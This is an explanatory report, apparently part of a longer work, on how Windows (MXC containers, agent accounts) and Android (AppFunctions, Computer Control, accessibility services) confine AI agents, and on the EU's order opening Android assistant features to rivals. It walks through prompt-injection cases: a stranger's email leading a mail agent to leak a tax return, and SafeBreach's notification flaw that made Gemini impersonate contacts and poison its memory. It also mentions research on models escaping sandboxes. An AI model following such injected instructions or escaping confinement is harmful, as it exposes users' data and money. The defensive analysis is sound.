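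At first, session containers supported only non-interactive sessions, which were enough for a long-running background program but not for screen automation. By October, Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* described them as having a graphical environment in which agents could interact with apps.

**Linux containers** run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which keeps a Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine. The agent sees the Windows folders that the policy mounts for it, each read-only or writable. This suits coding agents that rely on Linux tools, but not agents that have to operate Ana's Windows apps. In the June code, a policy that allowed only certain internet hosts depended on filtering rules inside the same container as the code they restricted.

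**Micro-virtual machines** are meant for the riskiest work. They use the processor's virtualisation features to separate the agent from the Windows kernel, which makes a flaw in that kernel much harder to exploit from inside. Microsoft justified the extra layer by citing research in which language models were developing the ability to escape sandboxes. One version, NanVix, copies the permitted folders into a temporary area and copies changed files back when the program exits normally. According to the developer's notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the documentation claims that NanVix starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. Such a small guest system can run a script but isn't suited to running Outlook. The agent can still affect the user's disk through any folder it can write to, because changed files are copied back.

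Writing a policy takes trial and error, and an agent that can't access a file it needs may get stuck. Clubic describes three modes that help. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow, learning mode also records the blocked attempt, and permissive mode records the attempt but allows it. These records are available only for process containers on Windows. They are likely to help less with an agent than with an ordinary program, because the same request may lead an agent to different files next time. A developer who widens the policy after every refusal will gradually restore the ambient authority the container was meant to remove.

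### Identities and company policies

Microsoft intended the agent workspace to let anyone observe an agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's. Its principles also call for a tamper-evident log that Windows could use to verify what an agent did. In November 2025, it described a more modest mechanism, in which administrators could follow agent accounts with the account and event-log tools they already use (Microsoft, 2025). Because the agent has its own account, administrators can identify it in the log without relying on the agent's own summary.

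Windows assigns each session container either a local identity, which exists on one PC, or an Entra identity. Entra is Microsoft's cloud directory, where organisations keep their employees' accounts, and an Entra identity could let a company recognise an agent on more than one machine. In the code that Holmwood read, MXC passed a short-lived Entra token to Windows and did not store it. When each run gets a new local account, the account name in the log is of little use after Windows removes the account, unless the developer has recorded which agent it belonged to and what the user had asked for.

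Companies can also set rules through Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing employees' devices. A public preview announced in the same November 2025 post let administrators turn the agent workspace and connectors on or off, or choose more permissive policies for groups such as developers. Administrators can also disable WSL containers or restrict which servers the feature downloads software from, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026). Microsoft's security software for companies can show the files, processes and network connections that a WSL container uses.

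Microsoft also plans to let administrators set their own limits on process containers, whatever the developer's policy allows. This matters because otherwise the agent's developer also decides how tightly to confine it. Ana has no administrator to set such limits. The JSON file on her laptop comes from the developer, and she may never see it.

### What Microsoft has released and what it will defend

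MXC went from announcement to general availability in about four months. In July, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) described it as an early preview with process and session isolation. It became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Both process and session containers require Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and session containers need a slightly newer update on some versions. Micro-virtual machines were still experimental. The Intune policies and the Entra controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's would come later, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). In October, a team could therefore give an agent a separate local account, but did not yet have the company-wide attribution that Microsoft had announced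 in June.

MXC is a component for developers, so Ana can't turn it on for an agent that doesn't use it. IlSoftware.it lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the products that already supported it, with Claude Code and others to follow. Users may still have to turn the sandbox on in a product that supports it. In the Copilot app, they do this by selecting a project and enabling the "Sandbox new sessions" option.

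In October 2025, when the agent workspace was still experimental, Microsoft said that it rests on recognised security boundaries. Microsoft also said it would defend those boundaries under its published servicing criteria, the rules it uses to decide which flaws deserve a security update. If an agent broke through one of them to open Ana's files without permission, Microsoft would be expected to treat this as a vulnerability.

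In the June version of MXC's README, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the generated policies were too permissive. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that the developers removed this warning on 6 October, the day before the first stable release, but that no container type changed with it. It still describes MXC as protection more against accidents than against a determined attacker.

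That caution seems right, because deleting a warning does not commit Microsoft to fixing every escape. Session containers use separate accounts, so Microsoft's promise about the agent workspace may well cover them, but that promise predates MXC and doesn't mention it. A team whose agent runs code from strangers should get a clear answer from Microsoft before relying on a process container alone.

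Outside developers were divided. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter had "approximately zero confidence" in the code and thought its documentation read as if a language model had been told to make things work at all costs. Another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Others thought it valuable to have one company set up each system's sandbox correctly, since developers who build their own often make mistakes. These comments are first impressions, not audits. The programmer Simon Willison objected more specifically that a layer over several technologies can only offer what each of them enforces. For instance, the macOS version can't by itself restrict an agent to named internet hosts.

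### Separate accounts on Ana's laptop

With these tools, a team could confine each of Ana's agents fairly closely. The mail agent would run in a session container that can read only the folder of documents she often sends out. The coding agent would run in a process container with access to its project folder, and the sub-agent that runs the tests would have its own process container with no network access. The developer has to make sure that the sub-agent's policy allows no more than the coding agent's, because the specification that Holmwood reproduces has no field for a parent agent. But the sub-agent's restrictions would hold regardless of its prompt.

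This arrangement would keep the mail agent away from Ana's source code and the passwords in her browser, and stop it from leaving a note in the project folder for the coding agent to find. Separate accounts alone do not guarantee this. If Ana keeps the project in Documents and chooses "Allow always" for both agents under the 2025 preview, both can write there, and the coding agent can find the mail agent's note.

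Revocation becomes easier too. Ana can stop the mail agent and remove its access without changing her own password or interrupting the other agents.

The stranger's email may still work if last year's tax return is in the shared folder, as it could with a chosen folder on a Mac. Network rules won't help much, because the attachment leaves through the mail server, which the agent has to reach. The mail server will still record Ana as the sender. The log on the PC can at least record that the mail agent opened the file, though not which message led it to do so.

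Microsoft acknowledges this weakness and warns in its documentation that prompt injection can lead an agent to leak data or install malware. It also says Windows Defender protects against prompt injection, but gives no success rate. Copilot Actions may ask for additional approval before a sensitive step, which could stop the email to an unknown address. As with Gemini on the Mac, though, this depends on the agent's own software. IlSoftware.it raises the same objection to MXC, arguing that data an agent may legitimately read still needs finer permissions and some control over where the agent sends it.

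A Windows account identifies the agent but not the task it is doing. Windows can detect that the mail agent is trying to open the tax return, but not whether Ana asked for a summary of her mail or a reply to her accountant. Creating a new account for every run would tie permissions more closely to the task. The runtime could start one session to summarise the mail, with no documents shared, and another to answer the accountant, with only the folder needed for that reply. Windows would enforce these limits. However, the runtime would have to choose the folders from Ana's request before the model reads anything from a stranger, and many requests don't specify which files are needed.

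## Android: app functions and a virtual screen

On Android, as on an iPhone, an agent that Ana installs as an ordinary app normally can't open her other apps' files or press their buttons. Google has been building two ways for approved assistants, such as its own Gemini, to act inside other apps. Google's Android team announced both in February 2026 in *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026).

AppFunctions lets an app's developer declare operations that an agent may call, much like Apple's App Intents. Computer Control lets the assistant operate the app's normal interface on a virtual display that the user doesn't have to watch. Agents can also use Android's older accessibility service, which is open to far more apps and gives them much broader access.

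### How an app function call works

Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a task app that declares a function for creating a task with a title, a due time and a location. Google compares such functions to the tools of MCP, the protocol behind the Windows connectors, but these functions run on the phone. Because each input has a type, a caller can't put a street name where the function expects a date, though it can still supply the wrong date.

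Suppose a taxi company wants agents to be able to book rides. Its developer writes a "book ride" function that takes a pickup point, a destination and a type of car, and adds a description in plain language. Google's software library turns these declarations into an XML file, which Android indexes when the user installs or updates the app. The app also needs a service to carry out the calls. Google requires the developer to protect this service with a permission that only the system holds, so other apps can't call it directly. From Android 17, an app can also register functions while it is running, such as those that exist only while a certain screen is open.

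An agent finds the function by searching Android's index. It receives the description and the list of inputs, which its runtime can add to the model's context. Developers can also include general guidance on how to combine their app's functions. Outside companies write all of this text, so a dishonest developer could try to plant a prompt injection in it, as with the Markdown instructions for Siri.

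When the model chooses the function, the runtime asks Android to execute it. Android first checks whether the calling app has the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which apps also need to search other apps' functions. It then checks whether the app is on a list of approved agents, identified by package name (an app's unique name on Android) and signing certificate. Google can change this list without updating the whole operating system. In a copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation, which makes an Android variant without Google's services, only privileged system apps can have the permission. Other versions of the code grant it more freely and use the list to restrict which agents get access.

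Android next looks up whether this agent may use this app. According to *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of a guide to Android's source code, the system may have granted access in advance, the user may have allowed or refused it, or someone may have set it with a developer tool. Android also checks that the function is enabled, since an app can switch its own functions on and off.

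If every check succeeds, Android passes the request to the taxi app, waking it if necessary, and gives it the calling agent's package name and signing certificate. The app's own code then books the ride under the app's user ID, using Ana's existing login, and returns the result. The result can include temporary access to particular files, but the agent never gets access to all of the app's storage.

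Few agents can use this system yet. In May 2026, Google described Gemini's integration as a private preview and said that only a limited number of apps and agents could use the entire process. McCullough reported that Gemini could already fetch photos from Samsung's gallery app and handle calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several manufacturers. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Android ha già una gabbia per gli agenti AI, ma è vuota* compared the framework to an empty cage, because almost no outside developers had built functions for it. But the article also called it sensible to put the restrictions in place first, since Google had restricted apps' access to location and background data only after things went wrong.

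A team building its own agent can declare functions for Gemini to call and test them with Google's developer tools. Its agent can't call app functions without approval, although the European Union has ordered Google to open these routes to rivals.

### How a Computer Control session works

Computer Control is for apps that have no suitable function. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded can use it. The assistant needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. In Android's source code, the system grants it only to apps whose signing certificate is on a built-in list. Ana can't grant this permission to an agent she has downloaded.

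The assistant first requests a session for up to six apps, which it may use one after another. Android, not the assistant, then shows Ana a dialog asking whether the assistant may operate those apps. 9to5Google found the matching setting, called "Screen automation", in a test version of Android 16. Its choices were "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". Only the Google app appeared in the list, and only on Pixel 10 phones.

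Ana has to unlock the phone before a session can begin, but the assistant can request a display that stays usable after the phone locks, according to the news site Android Authority. She can then put the phone in her pocket while the assistant keeps working.

During the session, Android runs the chosen app on a virtual display. The assistant takes a screenshot, the model picks the next step, and Android delivers it to the app as a simulated tap, swipe or text entry. The loop then repeats. Meanwhile, Ana can use her own screen and keyboard. Android keeps permission dialogs off the virtual display, so an assistant can't approve a new permission for itself by tapping "Allow".

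Ana can also open a live view of the virtual display and take control of it. The assistant can hand control to her too, for example when a payment needs her confirmation.

The virtual display partly solves the problem of working in parallel. Ana and the assistant no longer compete for one screen, but according to Google's guide only one session can be active at a time, so two agents can't operate apps at once. The virtual display also doesn't come with a separate account, unlike an agent workspace on Windows. The taxi app opens with Ana's login, saved addresses and payment card. Google presents this as an advantage because the assistant can use information already in the app, but it also means the app acts with all of Ana's authority on the virtual display.

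Google began with a small preview in selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and South Korea, on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still called Computer Control "upcoming" in August 2026. Companies have firmer limits on this automation than Ana does. According to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, Android blocks it inside work profiles, the separate area for an employer's apps. On company-owned phones, administrators can also turn it off outside the work profile.

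### Ordering a taxi by each route

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to order a taxi to the hotel mentioned in an email about a conference. App functions and a virtual screen give the assistant very different access to the taxi app.

With the "book ride" function, the assistant sees the inputs it must fill in and whatever the function returns, perhaps a fare and an arrival time. With Computer Control, it sees everything on the screen, which may include Ana's saved addresses, the last digits of her card and messages from the driver. If the model runs on a server, screenshots of all this leave the phone. An attacker can also put a prompt injection in a driver's message or an advertisement, which the model would then read from the screen.

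The function limits the mistakes the assistant can make. The assistant can still choose the wrong hotel or time, or book a ride when Ana only wanted the price, but it can't change her saved card because the company hasn't declared a function for that. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* warns that without manual checks at each step, Gemini could pick the wrong contact or make an incorrect purchase. The concern seems reasonable, since a function runs in the background and Ana may have no screen on which to notice the error.

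With Computer Control, the assistant can make the same mistakes and many others. It might add a tip, choose the most expensive car, accept new terms or delete a saved address. The session limits it to the approved apps, but inside the taxi app it can press nearly any button Ana can. It may also press the wrong button after the company redesigns a screen.

A function call is much easier to check before it happens because the operation, destination and type of car are explicit. The taxi app can refuse an implausible address or open its own screen asking Ana to confirm the fare. The assistant's runtime can apply its own rules to the same values. Android itself checks only whether the agent may call the app and whether the function is enabled.

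With Computer Control, Android handles a tap at a position on the screen and has no general way to determine whether the button there means "Confirm ride" or "Back". The taxi app's code distinguishes the two, but Google's guide describes no step that notifies the app that an assistant pressed the button. So the most important check depends on the assistant recognising that it is about to spend money.

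The logs give only limited evidence of what an agent did. For function calls, Android's source code contains an access history that records the agent, the target app, the time, the duration and the type of interaction. It can also hold a link back to the conversation and an identifier that groups related calls. But *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control* lists no column for the function's name or inputs. The history could show that Gemini called the taxi app at 18:05, but not whether it booked a ride or cancelled one. The agent also supplies the description of the interaction, so a compromised agent could label its action as a response to Ana's request.

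Google's Computer Control guide mentions no log at all. For either route, the taxi company would probably record an ordinary booking by Ana.

Neither route lets Android determine whether the hotel's address came from the conference organiser or from a stranger who sent Ana a false correction. Google's example of combining apps has the same weakness. An agent uses an email app's search function to find a recipe, then a shopping app's function to add the ingredients to a list. An instruction hidden in the email would reach the model along with the recipe, even though both calls were properly authorised.

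App functions are the safer route, but developers have to write them, and some may not want to. Android Authority's article points out that if people complete tasks through an assistant, they may stop caring which app does the work. A taxi company that depends on customers seeing its own screens therefore has some reason not to declare its best functions. The only official route to that app would then be Computer Control, which is harder to check.

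### Hiding sensitive views

A developer can keep an operation out of AppFunctions by not declaring it, or by disabling it later. Developers have less say over Computer Control, which Google says works without changes to their apps. Google's guide lists no way to opt out or to exclude a screen.

Android has some general tools for hiding what is on the screen. The oldest, FLAG_SECURE, is often used by banking apps. It keeps a window out of screenshots and off displays that Android doesn't classify as secure. Since Android 15, developers can also mark part of a screen as sensitive, and Android then hides the whole window while the user is sharing the screen. A third setting, added in Android 14, hides a button or text field from accessibility services that aren't declared as accessibility tools.

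The taxi company could apply FLAG_SECURE to the screen with Ana's saved cards, but Google doesn't say in its Computer Control guide whether the assistant's screenshots respect any of these settings. The company would have to test this on a phone that supports Computer Control. Even if the screenshot comes out blank, FLAG_SECURE doesn't block taps, and an assistant that has seen the same app elsewhere might guess where a button is. The setting also prevents Ana from taking her own screenshot of the page, which may annoy her if she wants a record of her booking.

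An app can better protect a dangerous action by requiring something the assistant doesn't have, such as Ana's fingerprint. She would then have to approve the payment herself, whichever route the assistant had used.

### Accessibility services

Android's accessibility services let apps such as screen readers describe the screen aloud and operate it for people who can't do so themselves. A service can receive the text and layout of whatever app is open, press its buttons and perform gestures. An ordinary app can include an accessibility service, which the user turns on in the phone's settings. That single setting gives the service access to nearly every app, including apps installed later.

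Other developers have long used accessibility services for purposes besides accessibility. Cobrowse's *Full device remote control*, the documentation for a customer-support product, explains how support staff can use one to control a person's entire phone, including its settings. Cobrowse had to revise its instructions after Google changed the Play Store's rules for such apps.

For a developer whose agent isn't on Google's approved list, this is the most obvious way to automate other apps, and it works even with apps that declare no functions. But Ana would have to give the agent access to far more than the taxi app, and it would operate on the screen she is using.

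Criminals use the same access. Google believes apps that abuse accessibility services remain a primary route for fraud and scams, according to Help Net Security's *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* (2026). Such an app can read private data, install malware and stop the user from uninstalling it.

Google has therefore narrowed the route in stages. Since Android 13, an app from outside an app store normally can't use an accessibility service until the user lifts an extra restriction in the settings. Android 17 goes further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional mode that includes defences against targeted attacks. It allows accessibility services only from verified apps that Google classifies as accessibility tools, which mainly help people with disabilities. General-purpose agents can't use this route while the mode is on.

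It may be hard to distinguish accessibility tools from agents used for convenience. An agent that orders a taxi by voice is a convenience for Ana, but it may be the most useful accessibility tool on the phone for someone who can't use a touchscreen. Both would use the same software, and it would need the same access.

Advanced Protection also comes closer to providing a trustworthy record with its Intrusion Logging feature, which users have to turn on separately. It stores encrypted logs of app activity and other security events on Google's servers for 12 months. The user can decrypt the logs, but neither the user nor Google can delete them early, so an agent that took over the phone couldn't erase the logs of its earlier activity. Google designed them for investigating spyware, so they probably won't show which request led an agent to act.

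### Google's safeguards for Gemini

*Android's Agentic Future* describes how Google intends to keep Gemini under the user's control. Gemini automates a task only when the user asks, and only in apps the user allows. It should require confirmation before a purchase. While Gemini is working, a notification that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen, and the user can choose "View progress" to watch.

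The early preview includes some of these controls. McCullough described the live view and manual takeover as available to its users, and Android's consent dialog controls which apps Gemini may enter. Google promised other controls for later. It said settings for turning on Gemini's automation for specific apps would arrive "later this year", and that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used.

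In late August, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found a new "Agents" page in a test version of a quarterly Android update. The page was meant to list agents that can see information or act within apps, but it was empty. Neither the improved Privacy Dashboard nor Halo, a planned indicator for agents working in the background, had arrived. Li (2026), in *Here's everything new in Android 17 QPR2 Beta 5 [Gallery]*, expected the finished update in December.

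As on the Mac, purchase confirmation depends on Gemini's own software. Google says that Gemini is "designed to" ask, which describes the intention but not how often Gemini fails to ask. A taxi booking may also charge Ana's card without showing a payment screen.

Google also says it is building defences into Android against prompt injection for when Gemini acts on the user's behalf. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) describes a flaw, found by the security company SafeBreach, that shows why they are needed. Messages that arrived as ordinary notifications on Android could change Gemini's spoken answers, make it impersonate a trusted contact, set off connected tools and plant false information in its long-term memory. Google fixed the flaw by improving the classifiers that check content on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence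 that anyone had used it in a real attack.

Google could protect users quickly with this fix because it didn't require a phone update. But the fix did not change what Gemini was allowed to do, and a permission check would have found nothing wrong, as with Ana's tax return. If another message gets past the classifier, the damage will depend on which apps and tools Gemini can reach then.

### Approved agents and the limits of approval

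Critics could object that Android gives an approved agent all-or-nothing access. Once Gemini may call the taxi app, it may call every function the app has enabled, with any inputs those functions accept. Ana can't let Gemini request a fare without also letting it book a ride, and she can't limit rides to 30 euros.

Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface addresses part of this objection by adding sessions and a form of user control to AppFunctions. Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), generated on 28 August, lists these changes. The timing suggests that they belong to the same quarterly update as the "Agents" page.

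An agent creates a session by naming the apps it wants to use, and Android asks the user for consent where necessary. According to Google's *AppInteractionSession*, Android can keep this consent for the whole session, so an agent that uses an app twice for the same task needs consent only once. Android closes the session when it reaches a maximum lifetime. Sessions are the closest any of the three companies has come to tying permission to a task. Gemini could open one session for the taxi and another for summarising Ana's mail, and neither would need access to the other's apps. However, the agent decides what counts as a task, and the documentation still includes the older way of calling a function without a session.

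Google's *AppInteractionManager* describes new settings screens that list all agents, the apps that one agent can use, or the agents that can use one app. Another screen covers a single pair, such as Gemini and the taxi app. None of them lets the user choose separately for each function or input, so the objection still holds on this point.

According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, Android by default gives the calling agent "always allow" access to an app unless the app's developer has declared support for the new user control. Ana can withdraw this access in the settings, but only if she knows it exists. Google says it will ignore this declaration in a future release, which probably means that automatic access will eventually end for all apps.

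The target app can set finer limits. Because the taxi app receives the agent's package name and certificate with each call, it could let Gemini request fares freely but require Ana's confirmation for a booking over 30 euros. The app is a sensible place for this rule because the company knows what its functions do and what a normal fare is. But every developer would have to write their own rules, and Ana would have to trust each of them to do it well.

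As on the Mac, the rules also can't separate two agents inside one approved app, because every call carries the same name and certificate.

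## The European Union's order on who may hold an assistant's permissions

Google and the phone makers decide which assistants can call app functions or operate apps on Android's virtual screen. A user can allow Gemini to book a taxi, but can't give the same access to an agent they have downloaded. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open both features, and nine other Android features, to rival assistants in the European Union.

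The order is based on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest digital platforms. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that these duties apply in advance, whereas ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective access to the features its operating system controls, equal to the access its own services have. It may restrict this access only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity, and it must justify them.

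The Commission can specify what this means for one company in a six-month procedure. It opened the procedure for Google on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes the decision as legally binding, but to fine Google, the Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance case.

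### The 11 features

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the features that Google must open. Five of them are especially sensitive, so Google may reserve those for certified assistants. It must open the other six to any app.

| Feature | What an assistant can do with it | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised access to on-device data | Search the data that apps have chosen to share, in one place | Yes |
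| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, based on the screen, location and other context | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Call the functions that apps declare (AppFunctions) | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window (Computer Control) | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, control media and use other system functions | Yes |
| Long-press invocation | Open when the user holds the home button or navigation handle | No |
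| Always-on hotword detection | Start when the user says a wake word, even with the display off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive continuous input from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors | No |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models already installed with Android | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking at it | No |

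Structured integration also covers Google's own apps. According to The Hacker News, a security news site that compared the final text with the draft, paragraph 55 allows a certified assistant to retrieve and draft Gmail messages, manage calendar events, take content from Drive and Docs, read and send text messages, and place phone calls. An outside mail agent could therefore do much of its work on Ana's phone through declared functions, without simulating taps.

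Google must let an app hide sensitive views from an assistant that controls it through screen automation. Google may also let developers block automation in parts of their apps, but it doesn't have to.

Google can't restrict which kinds of app use the six open features or for what purpose, but it can still require the user's consent, encryption and isolation of the app's process. Most of the restricted features let an assistant act in other apps, so the split is roughly between acting and reading. Reading alone can still cause serious harm. If Ana has allowed an uncertified assistant to watch her screen, it could read her open tax return and upload the contents over its own network connection without using any restricted feature.

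Google can ask the Commission to move a feature to the restricted list if it shows good cause. Ambient data seems the obvious candidate.

### Certification, suspension and the user's waiver

Suppose Ana wants to replace Gemini with an assistant made by a small company. To get the restricted features, the company would apply to the Qualified AI Assistant Programme, which Google has to set up. It could apply to Google or to a Trusted Certification Authority, an outside body that Google has approved. Certification by these bodies is free, and every applicant should have a decision within four weeks.

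The decision limits what the certifier may test. According to The Hacker News, the certifier may check whether the assistant asks the user again before a sensitive or irreversible action, whether it minimises accidental data disclosure, and whether it meets a baseline for mobile app security. It may also check whether the assistant resists attacks that would override what the user wants, including those through its inputs. Google must go to the Commission before adding any other checks, and Gemini has to meet the same conditions.

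These are sensible things to test. An assistant that reliably asked again before sending a file to a new address would have stopped the stranger from getting Ana's tax return. But a certifier tests only one version of the assistant, and the developer may replace the model a month later. The programme's terms will have to specify when a changed assistant needs a new test.

Google writes those terms and approves the outside certifiers, although its terms for certifiers must be reasonable and non-discriminatory. According to The Hacker News, the text prevents Google from revoking a certificate issued by an outside certifier, though Google can withdraw its approval of the certifier. The legal commentary in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) instead interprets paragraph 134 as putting Google in charge of revoking certifications. Google complains that it must have the power to revoke, which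 fits the first reading better.

Under paragraph 131, Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm. Google must give this evidence to the Commission and the certifiers. A developer who appeals should get an answer within a month. The suspension power covers an assistant whose maker is stealing messages. It is less clear whether it covers an assistant whose maker is honest but that strangers can easily hijack, because that weakness may not count as a harmful "practice".

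Under paragraph 135, Google has to let users waive the certification requirement for a particular service on a particular device, and it can't hide the option in Android's developer mode. Ana could therefore give screen automation to an agent that isn't certified, even one that failed certification, much as she can give an agent Full Disk Access on a Mac. The waiver may also be the only practical way for an experimental or home-made agent to get this access if it has no company to seek a certificate for it.

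### Deadlines

Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027. Final terms are due by 1 May, when applications open, so the first certified assistants could appear by the end of that month. Google must release the features in Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027.

Google has a later deadline for one part of hotword detection, letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It has until Android 19, and 1 August 2028 at the latest. Ana could then call one assistant to order a taxi and another to translate a conversation, without changing a setting in between. Apple (2026) argued in the consultation on the draft that concurrent access would make it harder for Android to balance power use, heat and user experience. Google has to offer always-on detection only on phones that already have the necessary chip.

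### What changed after April

The April draft had no restricted features and no certification programme. Its paragraph 134 forbade Google from restricting who could benefit. It allowed a verification process only if neutral third parties ran it, and only for apps on the Play Store. Most of the Android features were due on 1 January 2027, seven months earlier than in the final text. Concurrent listening was due on the same date.

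The draft described 13 features. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 of these in the final decision, with only a separate right to contribute proactive suggestions removed. The Commission counts 11, probably because it now describes access to Google's own apps, a separate item in the draft, as part of structured integration.

Two less prominent changes affect how outsiders can check on Google. The draft would have required Google to provide public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final text automatically requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, and the Commission has to request the others. Also, where the draft required an API (a documented interface that other programs can call), the final text often requires a result and lets Google use any technical means to achieve it. A rival can test whether a documented interface works as described,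 but checking a result requires comparing how well Gemini and its rivals perform, which is slower and easier to dispute.

### Google's case

Google's first argument is that the features are powerful. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two heads of Android security, warn that malware authors want hidden, continuous access to microphones and screens. The Commission accepts that some of the features are sensitive, so it allows certification for five. Google's complaint is strongest against the other six, because even an unvetted app can request access to the microphone and the screen.

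Google's own practice causes part of this problem. Outside apps need the user's permission to use these sensors, but Google's services have been using them with fewer consent steps and privacy indicators. The decision applies the same lighter requirements to rivals. Since it requires equal treatment, Google could reduce the risk by making the prompts and indicators stronger for all services, including Gemini.

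Google also claims that prompt injection can compromise even an honest assistant. This is true, and it applies to Gemini, where SafeBreach found the notification flaw. Prompt injection therefore justifies restricting what any assistant can do, but it gives little reason to prefer Google's.

Kleidermacher and Liderman conclude from these risks that Google and the phone makers must keep the final say over which agents to approve, suspend or remove. They argue that outside developers don't have the same incentive to protect a phone's owner, and that only Google and the phone makers have the necessary threat data and are directly responsible to users. Google probably would be among the first to notice a dangerous assistant. But it also competes with the assistants it would be judging, and it could report a threat without having sole power to exclude a rival.

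They also object to the waiver, calling such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who are skilled at talking people through settings. The objection is serious because a caller posing as Ana's bank could persuade her to install and approve an "assistant", which would then be able to operate her apps in the background through screen automation. A delay before the waiver takes effect might help, though Google would have to show that the delay didn't add unnecessary friction.

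### The Commission's case and its critics

The Commission starts from the claim, which is hard to deny, that an assistant can't compete with Gemini unless it can do similar things on the phone. Although Google points out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, those apps run in their own sandboxes and can't order a user's groceries through a supermarket's app.

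The Commission also claims that rivals can have this access with robust safeguards. According to The Hacker News, Google may protect the system but can't hold outside companies to a stricter standard than its own services. This is fair in principle, and it may make Gemini safer, because Gemini must now take any precaution that Google demands of rivals.

The claim holds only if certifiers can measure whether an assistant is safe enough, and they may not yet be able to. Wolters Kluwer points out that "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" is not a testable standard, and Google's engineers say that existing European standards don't yet deal with agents in detail. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, for example, all the successful attacks came from a single scenario, so a certifier who left it out would have found no weakness.

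Wolters Kluwer's main objection is the opposite of Google's. It argues that the five restricted features cover most of what makes an assistant useful, so a rival can't match Gemini until it passes a process that Google designs. Conditions about a developer's reputation and policies seem to concern trust in the developer more than the integrity of Android. The Commission rejected that kind of reasoning in a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It told Apple that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from Article 6(7), and that distrust of outsiders doesn't justify a restriction.

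There is a good reason for the inconsistency. A headset that connects to an iPhone doesn't usually read strangers' messages and then decide what to do in the owner's other apps. *Keeping the Gate* itself suggests that the Commission may see agents as a different kind of risk. The criticism of Google's role is harder to answer, because a competitor applying a vague test can exclude good assistants as well as bad ones. Much will depend on the draft terms due in February.

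### Google's appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul both the Android decision and a separate order to share search data. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google argues Android is already open to other services.

Google also asked the court to suspend an order while the case continues, but this request seems to concern only search data. In CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order*, a Google spokesperson justifies the request by citing the search order's risk to users' privacy. The Android deadlines therefore continue to apply. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a review by the law firm Macfarlanes, reported on 2 November that the court had given no timetable for ruling on the suspension. It also noted that a victory for Google would be unprecedented and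 would help other gatekeepers resist such detailed orders.

### Apple's Trusted System Agent

The Android decision doesn't bind Apple, but Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone, and Apple has proposed another way to comply. In its reply to the April draft, Apple described a "trusted OS agent", a part of the operating system that would stand between rival assistants and the user's apps and data. A rival would send its request to this agent, which would check it against the system's protections and what the user had asked for, then carry out the permitted operation. For example, a rival might ask for Ana's flight number and receive only the number, without access to her mailbox.

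In June, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) gave the proposal its current name, Trusted System Agent. Apple said it had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the new agent over 18 months, and that the Commission had rejected this and every other proposal. Apple therefore withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU. Users there can still run Siri AI on the Mac, where they can also give a rival's agent very broad access.

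A Commission official gave a different account in a Financial Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple’s ‘Trusted System Agent’ Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built*. The official said that contact about the idea had been limited, and that Apple had provided no concrete proposal or details beyond the general concept and had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay the compliance".

The same report says that Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025 but had not yet built the agent, because it wanted assurances from the EU before starting. The blogger John Gruber defends this as reasonable, since Apple could spend up to two years on a system for Europe only to learn that the Commission wouldn't accept it. He also finds Apple's account of how detailed the proposal was more credible than the Commission's, because Apple spoke on the record and the Commission's official did not.

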